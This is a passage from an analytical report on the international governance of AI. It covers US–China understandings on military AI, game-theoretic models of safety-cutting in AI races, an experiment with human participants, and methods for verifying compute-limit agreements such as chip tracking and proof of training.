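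These arguments partly conflict. If armed enemies ignore laws, they will also ignore existing humanitarian law, which then can't be sufficient against them. The Red Cross replies that the existing rules don't adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons.

Opponents of a treaty could accept a ban on weapons that search a wide area for hours if they were still allowed target lock, which would give them most of what they say they need. Such a ban would be difficult because a single drone, such as the Hornet, may be able to do both.

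### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States have made some progress outside the UN. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment appeared in the White House's account of their meeting. It was not a treaty and included no inspections.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to report.

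The channel could still be useful after an attack that nobody ordered. In the earlier example of accidental attacks by AI agents, cooperation lasted about ten rounds on average because the victim always retaliated. If the victim accepted an explanation sent over the channel in six cases out of ten, the chance of a breakdown would fall from 9.75% to about 4% per round, and cooperation would last about 25 rounds. However, a state that attacked on purpose could give the same explanation just as easily. The channel would work much better if each side also sent records that the other could check.

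The most recent understanding is broader and much less definite. It dates from 19 November 2026, when Trump was in China and the Geneva talks were still going on. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, later told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the talks mentions such an agreement. In Geneva, American delegates said only that the two presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons.

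The word "involved" is vague enough to cover both a commander who switches on a drone and lets it search for targets for a day and an analyst who studies one target for an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. He said that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations.

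### What an unwritten promise can change

Suppose two states promise each other not to use AI in some way, but put nothing in writing and cannot check whether the other complies. Whether the promise achieves anything depends on which game they are playing.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 1 by breaking the promise if its rival keeps it, and also gains 1 if its rival breaks it. The promise doesn't alter any of these payoffs, so both states break it. To change the result, a breach must carry a cost. If a state that breaks its word has a probability d of being caught and loses k when that happens, it keeps the promise only if

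dk > 1.

With d at 0.3 and k at 2, the expected loss is 0.6 and the promise fails. If k were 4, the expected loss would be 1.2 and the promise would hold. Publishing a written promise can raise k, because a leader can't then deny having made it. Inspections raise d. The understanding that Bessent described includes neither a published text nor inspections.

Detection can be less reliable when states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose another round follows with a probability of 0.9, and a state that cheats gains 1 in every round until its rival finds out, after which both cheat for good. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery in each round is below one in nine, or about 11%. Two states that expect a long relationship can therefore sustain an agreement with quite poor intelligence. But the chance of discovering how long Chinese or American officers spend reviewing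 a list of targets may be even lower than that.

In a stag hunt, neither state wants to break the promise as long as it expects the other to keep it. With the first section's payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. Suppose it is 60% confident before its rival makes the promise. If every state that intends to hold back would make the promise, and only half of the others would lie by making it, hearing the promise raises the state's confidence to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. That is enough for it to hold back, even without inspections.

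The promise has this effect only if some states that plan to build would refuse to make it. A state that plans to build gets −0.5 if its rival holds back and −1 if its rival builds too, so it has a reason to promise restraint anyway. If every such state made the promise, confidence would stay at 60% and both sides would build. Trump and Xi would find each other's words more convincing if saying them had done the speaker some harm, for example by upsetting his own generals.

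The missing text causes another problem in a stag hunt, because the two sides have to agree on what counts as holding back. Suppose American officers approve every target, while Chinese officers approve a whole operation and leave the targets to software. Each government could honestly believe it was keeping the promise, and the Americans could still conclude that China was breaking it. Lamberth and Scharre's evidence that legal status matters little is no reason to leave an agreement unwritten, because the parties can use even a non-binding text to settle what they mean.

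The 2024 statement is the more useful of the two promises, even though it covers much less, because it concerns one decision that both governments already have strong reasons to keep under human control. The 2026 understanding also covers targeting software, where speed gives each side a reason to cheat and neither can monitor the other.

### Rules about what others can see

Governments could avoid some of these problems by regulating how a machine behaves instead of what software it runs. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on uncrewed ships, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies. The new agreement could specify how close an armed uncrewed vessel may come to another ship and how it must signal before it uses force. A crew with radar could see a breach at once, so d would be close to 1 and even a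 modest k would be enough.

A software update could change a vessel's behaviour overnight, so good conduct in peacetime would not guarantee good conduct in war. But such an agreement could start with only a few navies and would not require any of them to give up a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz also think it may be too early for limits on military AI, and see more promise in measures like this, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation.

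Lamberth and Scharre note that arms control agreements tend to build on earlier ones, and there is now less to build on. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia, which did the most to weaken the Geneva text, thus lost the treaty's limits on warheads, which inspectors can count, unlike software.

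## Does competition make developers cut safety?

Most of the arguments so far assume that competition makes developers less careful. In the games behind them, players usually either race or hold back, but a company can also cut safety by degrees, for instance by testing an AI system for two weeks instead of six. Researchers have used several models to study how far competitors would go, and a recent experiment put people in a similar position.

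### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

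A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to cut safety. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can let it win and expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ, which yields a payoff of almost s − Δ. Overtaking is not worthwhile if

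s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s,

which is the same as s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

For example, if e is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would expect a payoff of 0.3 from letting it win and almost 0.4 from overtaking. At 0.4, the second team expects 0.2 from letting the leader win and cannot do better by overtaking.

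| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A close race is therefore the most dangerous, and less hostile teams can be safe with a smaller gap in capability. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large lead leaves room for caution. But the model assigns capability to teams at random, so it doesn't show that racing to gain a lead is worth the risk.

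The percentages are high partly because a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose its chance of causing one were only 10%. With e at 0.5 and Δ at 0.2, the leader would cut its safety level further, from 0.4 to 0.2, because the second team would be willing to give up all its precautions to win. But the chance of disaster would be only 8%. Competition can therefore make developers much less careful without making a disaster likely.

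### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The second case is plausible because a company may know its budget and staff but not whether its approach will lead to powerful AI. The next table uses their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What teams know about capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
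|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about their capabilities each have an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises only to about 55% and its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.49, so neither team cuts safety. If they then learn each other's capability, there is a 75% chance that their capabilities differ by less than 1, in which case the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead.

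A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. But a weak team wins only if its rivals are even weaker, which limits how much these risks matter.

The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. When they know nothing, going from two teams to five lowers each team's chance of winning from one in two to one in five. A team's cut in safety does harm only if that team wins, so the expected harm from the cut falls, but the cut improves the team's chance of overtaking its best rival by as much as before. When the teams know everything, adding teams puts the leader under more pressure, because the average gap between the top two falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

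Both results have exceptions. If capability matters far more than cutting corners (μ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is weak only if all five teams are weak. If e and μ are both 0.5, telling two teams each other's capability lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, much as players do in Tan's suicide region. Mergers could reduce the danger in both models, but they would also concentrate power, which Katzke and Futerman consider a danger in itself.

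The finding about information does not necessarily count against inspections, because it concerns information about capability and teams in the model choose their precautions only once. Inspectors who checked precautions could help two teams stay careful for as long as each saw that the other was careful too.

### What makes a race decisive

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If a state's score is k higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

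1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the better state has only an even chance. When m is very large, the smallest lead settles the race. They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

Suppose that two states know they are equally capable and choose the same safety level s. If one cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. Winning is worth es more to it than letting the rival win, so it gains mεes/4. But it also has an even chance of winning with the less safe technology, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when

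s = 2/(em).

The next table uses this formula with e at 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Safety level of equal rivals | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

Decisive races are usually more dangerous because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. A government that believes a race is decisive will cut safety even if it is wrong, so exaggerated claims about how quickly and surely a technology will advance could make the race more dangerous.

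Emery-Xu and colleagues see this change in the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States could forecast how long the work would take. It hid its research, spent heavily and went ahead with the first nuclear test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was improbable, but some still worried.

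The Manhattan Project example doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because fear of a German bomb cannot explain all the risks the project took. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

### Learning where a rival stands

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. With m at 5 and e at 1, two states face a 60% chance of disaster if they learn they are equal, 47% if they learn that one is ahead by 0.5, and 17% if they learn that the gap is 1. A state that is far ahead can take more precautions, and the other state has less to gain by skipping them.

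Secrecy avoids the dangerous contest between states that know they are close, but it also leads a state to take risks because it wrongly fears it is behind. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when m is below about 6 and less dangerous when m is above it. This advantage disappears in the most decisive races, because as m becomes very large, their model turns into Armstrong and colleagues', which at these values gives a risk of about 49% under both secrecy and openness.

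Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four possibilities with historical cases.

| | States close in capability | States far apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa built six nuclear weapons without starting a race | The United States overestimated Soviet missiles and built many of its own |
| **Capabilities known** | The United States sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik | Argentina, Brazil and others stayed out of a nuclear race |

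The missile case is the most persuasive. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 in the United States. Accurate information might have prevented much of the American build-up.

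But most of these cases show how fast states worked, not how much safety they gave up. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States hurried its own into orbit within four months. The American response is good evidence that a visible rival makes a government move faster, but it doesn't show that the programme became more dangerous.

A losing state may also cause a disaster, by running risky tests of its own. In an extension of the model, both states' precautions affect the danger. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its care also benefits its rival if the rival wins. If e is 1, neither state knows anyone's capability, and both states' precautions matter equally, then each chooses half the safety it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless it would have chosen complete safety in that case. This extension seems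 closer to today's AI industry, in which several companies test and release powerful models.

### When unsafe conduct spreads

In the models so far, teams work out their best choice in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well. It uses an evolutionary model, in which a behaviour spreads if it earns more than the alternatives.

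In the model, developers race in pairs. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and works at a higher speed v. An unsafe developer has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers share the income from their products in each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If v is 1.5, an unsafe developer takes two-thirds as long to finish as a safe one, so its expected prize per round is 1.5 times as large, multiplied by its chance of avoiding a setback. The next table leaves out the income and sets the prize at 1 per round for a safe developer that wins alone. Developers that tie share the prize.

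| Payoff to one developer | r = 20% | r = 60% | r = 70% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against safe (T) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Both safe (R) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both unsafe (P) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| Safe against unsafe (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better for both developers | Both unsafe | Both safe | Both safe | Both safe |
| What spreads | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

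When r is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% here, developers do better if everyone is safe. But in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones earn more only if R + S is greater than T + P, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

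The game is a prisoner's dilemma at 60% and a stag hunt at 70%, where a developer whose rivals were all safe would want to be safe too. Unsafe conduct still spreads in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, because the safe ones lose every race against the unsafe ones. Playing tit for tat, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move, doesn't help them because an unsafe developer's early lead is enough to win. The dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

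The results are different in a long race, where income matters more than a distant prize. In one of the paper's examples, r is 60% and an unsafe developer also has a 10% chance in each round of being found out and losing that round's income. When half the developers are safe, they earn an average of 0.92 per round and the unsafe ones earn 0.83. Careful developers may therefore become careless as the prize gets close. A long race can also have the opposite dilemma, in which safe conduct spreads although developers would earn more if they all took risks.

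In the model, unsafe conduct gives the better outcome in a short race when r, the risk of a setback, is below 33%. Han and colleagues warn that regulation would do harm in that case. They find the same thresholds when the racing developers share the setback. But customers and bystanders can also be hurt, and counting their losses would make safety worthwhile at a lower risk.

### Penalties and rewards

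*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can respond to what others do. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response also slows the developer that makes it.

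Penalties can work even when they slow the developer imposing them as much as the one being punished. Suppose v is 1.5 and a penalty reduces both developers' speeds by 1.5. Neither can finish, so the unsafe one never collects the prize. Safe conduct then spreads whenever r is above 33%, which covers the whole dilemma zone. But if penalties slow the unsafe developer a lot and the one imposing them only a little, they also suppress unsafe conduct when r is only 20% and both developers would earn more by taking the risk.

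Rewards have to speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver. If a developer gives up 1.5 of its own speed to add 3 to a safe partner's, the value of r at which safe conduct gains an advantage over unsafe conduct falls from 78% to 44%. However, developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it, so few keep giving. Penalties work at least as well in most of the dilemma zone, but rewards, unlike penalties, don't discourage risk-taking when the risk is low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly very dangerous.

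This advice is reasonable if the worst outcome is that a developer loses its own investment. It is less convincing for AI that might kill people who had no part in the race. Uncertainty would then be a reason to impose penalties, because some unnecessary delay would be less harmful than the many deaths that a missing penalty could allow. The rewards in the model also speed up development, so a dangerous technology could arrive sooner.

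### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this race on people. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covered 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

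Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe more often in the 10% group, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

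Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one developer's carelessness makes others careless. But in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs of players, the figure fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes people careless is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship was the reverse.

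Every participant had a rival, and no comparison group played alone for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show how far competition reduced their caution. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier laboratory tournaments that address this question more directly. People in those tournaments often took more risks when doing so could improve their rank, especially if they were unlikely to win otherwise, but the effect depended on the rules. None of this shows how people behave when a mistake could harm the public, because players in the AI race risked only their own winnings.

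Han and colleagues used theoretical models in 2019 partly because data on the AI race were hard to get. Seven years later, Fernández Domingos and Han still describe the direct evidence as limited. To test the models on AI companies, researchers would need to know how far ahead or behind each company thought it was, and what precautions it dropped as a result. The safety reports that companies publish with their AI models describe the tests they ran, but can't show which other tests the companies would have run without a rival.

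## Can a secret breach be found in time?

A safety report is a company's own account of what it did, so a government that has agreed to hold back will want better evidence about its rival. It needs this evidence in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but for different reasons.

In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a state gains 1 by building while its rival refrains. Suppose the rival has a probability q of discovering the breach early enough to punish it by building too, which leaves both with −1. Cheating then has an expected payoff of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q, so the agreement holds if verification raises q above one-half.

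In the stag hunt, a state would break the agreement only if it feared that its rival would, so it needs assurance. Early discovery provides some assurance, because a state that finds a breach in time loses 1 instead of 2. The confidence it needs that its rival will comply falls from two-thirds to 40% when q is 0.5, and to 18% when q is 0.8.

Both results assume that a state discovers a rival's breach in time. The response window is the time between the breach and the point at which it becomes decisive. The state has to notice the breach, decide whether the evidence is good enough, and respond within this window.

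### Finding the chips

Most proposed agreements on advanced AI would limit computing power, because the best models need thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors can follow new chips fairly easily, since few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on searches for secret data centres.

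Chips already in use are harder to find. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the others. The remaining million would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. The next table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for undisguised sites, measured in Nvidia H100-equivalent chips.

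| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusually large for the building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | No |

The 10 MW threshold comes from one project, whose software recognised every data centre in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government can also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

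How much such a site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the reviewed proposals would ban training runs above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would reach the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the highest limit in less than ten months. A lower limit is therefore much harder to enforce.

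### Checking what known chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what it is being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator declares how it used its chips, inspectors check the declarations, and both sides work out whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time. A run can also be split into small pieces and spread over a much longer period. If it were spread over a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time.

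Inspectors could check declarations in several ways, including by monitoring power use, which differs between AI training and ordinary use. In one test, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and chip data, but the operators were not trying to deceive anyone. If a similar program wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 honest data centres, inspectors would have 50 false alarms to investigate while the time to respond was running out.

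*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) deals with deception more directly, using measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip. These include periods when the chip was secretly training a model while the operator had declared ordinary use. This is laboratory work, and the conditions are very different from those in a data centre with thousands of chips and an operator who has studied the detector.

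Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, where each group has fast connections inside it and very slow connections to anything outside it. Such a group could still answer users' questions, because that requires little data to pass in or out, but linking many groups for a large training run would be inefficient. However, developers are learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds.

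*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the maturity of 20 methods of monitoring or controlling chips. The methods it rates "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | What it could establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site has | Ready now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running a large load | Ready now; near-term for identifying AI work |
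| Software that classifies chip activity | Whether chips are training a model | Ready if operators cooperate; near-term if they don't |
| Chip registers and remote location checks | Where chips are | Near-term |
| Limits on connections between chips | Whether chips can combine for a large run | Near-term with outside equipment; speculative inside the chip |
| Proof of training | Which calculations produced a model | Needs research |
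| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research |

The ratings come from a review of published work, so they don't show how well any method would resist a determined government. Ansari emphasises that the methods a treaty between rivals would need most are rated among the least developed. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop security features of this kind, and another four years to get them into widespread use.

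*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could start using these three quickly, and sooner than the technical ones, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team.

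If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of detecting a breach, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 88%. But equipment at known data centres reveals little about a secret one. If only the three human layers could detect the breach, the chance would fall to 66%.

### Better algorithms and software in weapons

Limits on computing power also become less effective as developers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, and satellites would probably miss it. The agreement could lower its limit each year, but inspectors would then have far more sites to watch. They could not count algorithms the way they count chips, because a better algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads and on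 their laptops.

The software in a weapon is similarly hard to check. Besides rules about what outsiders can see, Lamberth and Scharre suggest inspecting the software or restricting computing hardware. Hardware limits would do little about a drone that runs its guidance program on a small onboard computer. Even with full access to the program, inspectors might not be able to predict how it would behave. Fujimoto and Benz say that researchers cannot yet interpret the inner workings of AI models well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Full access could also help an enemy learn how to fool the weapon.

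### When openness is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control in general is that the access needed to verify an agreement may also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access. An agreement has to allow enough access to deter cheating without making the inspected state unsafe.

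In their model, a state that arms secretly pays a cost c and succeeds in each period with probability λ. Success is worth g to it, compared with being caught and punished. If it fails, monitors detect the attempt with probability t. It loses the benefits of the agreement, v, if it is caught or if its new weapon becomes known. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the agreement deters cheating if

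(λ + (1 − λ)t)v ≥ λg − c.

For example, let v be 6, g be 20 and c be 1. If λ is 0.2, monitors must detect at least 37.5% of failed attempts. If λ rises to 0.3 because the state can arm faster, they must detect at least 76%. Suppose inspections able to detect more than 50% would reveal so much that the rival would do better to attack. An agreement is then possible only in the first case.

Without this danger, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating was, because they could increase monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

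In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the American invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared exposing the weaknesses of its forces, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

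Coe and Vaynman note that the rivalries they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure includes all the rivals' military spending, not just what they would have saved if inspections had been safe. But the cases show that the problem arose across very different states and weapons.

Inspections are probably safer where civilian companies own the sites and few other secrets are nearby. This would favour AI agreements if data centres served only businesses, but armed forces use commercial models too, so a data centre may also hold military secrets. Inspectors could also steal a model's weights, and a list of chip locations would help anyone planning sabotage.

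### Proof without disclosure

Baker and colleagues look for ways to check a declaration without revealing the model or its data. In one method, called proof of training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about the copy but would no longer match if the operator altered it. The inspectors later choose some intervals at random. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals and reports only whether the results match.

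If an operator has falsified 5% of the intervals and repeating a falsified interval always exposes it, inspectors who check 50 intervals have a 92% chance of finding at least one. But cheats may be able to design data that passes such a check, and the method doesn't cover chips the operator hasn't declared.

The two sides also have to agree on the equipment. Each would suspect that a recording device made by the other was stealing secrets or hiding evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device", so far only a schematic design, that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips for later checking, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Nvidia's H100 chips can already run approved code in a sealed area that hides the data from both sides, but the feature doesn't yet work across the many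 chips that train an advanced model.

Ansari thinks such equipment doesn't have to prevent break-ins, as long as they leave evidence. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Relying on access makes an early agreement possible but worsens Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the methods available today tend to be the most intrusive.

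*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the simpler solution of switching off chips that inspectors cannot check and verifying that they stay off. Inspectors would learn nothing about the owner's models from an idle chip. But owners would lose the use of their chips, which companies with billions of dollars invested in data centres would resist.

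### How long a rival needs to catch up

Whether any of these methods is good enough depends on how fast a cheating country could advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop improving their most advanced AI but continue safety research. The model is partly a test of Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040.

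If the follower cheats, it advances in two ways: through its own research, and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Suppose the gap between them is 100 points. The follower's own research closes 3.4 points a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts by gaining nearly 17 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But when the gap is 50 points, diffusion closes only about 6.7 a month, and when the gap is 10, only 1.3. If own research closes a points a month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap and the initial gap is G, catching up takes

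(1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months, or 12 months in this example. A leader that stops can therefore stay ahead for longer than its six-month lead suggests.

The pause stops research on better models, but both countries keep adding chips, for instance to serve customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. After two years, the follower's own research would close 13.6 points a month instead of 3.4, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about five months. In Gan's fuller model, where better AI also speeds up research, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two.

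The leader would see the same gap throughout the pause. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it.

### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at another 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 90% if both pause, 80% if only one advances and 60% if both advance. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

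| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks out alone (T) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause (R) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance (P) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses alone (S) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Two countries that agree to halt development face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, but a country that cheats without being discovered in time gets 3.2. If the victim discovers the breakout in time, it resumes development and both countries get 1.0. Cheating is therefore unattractive if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

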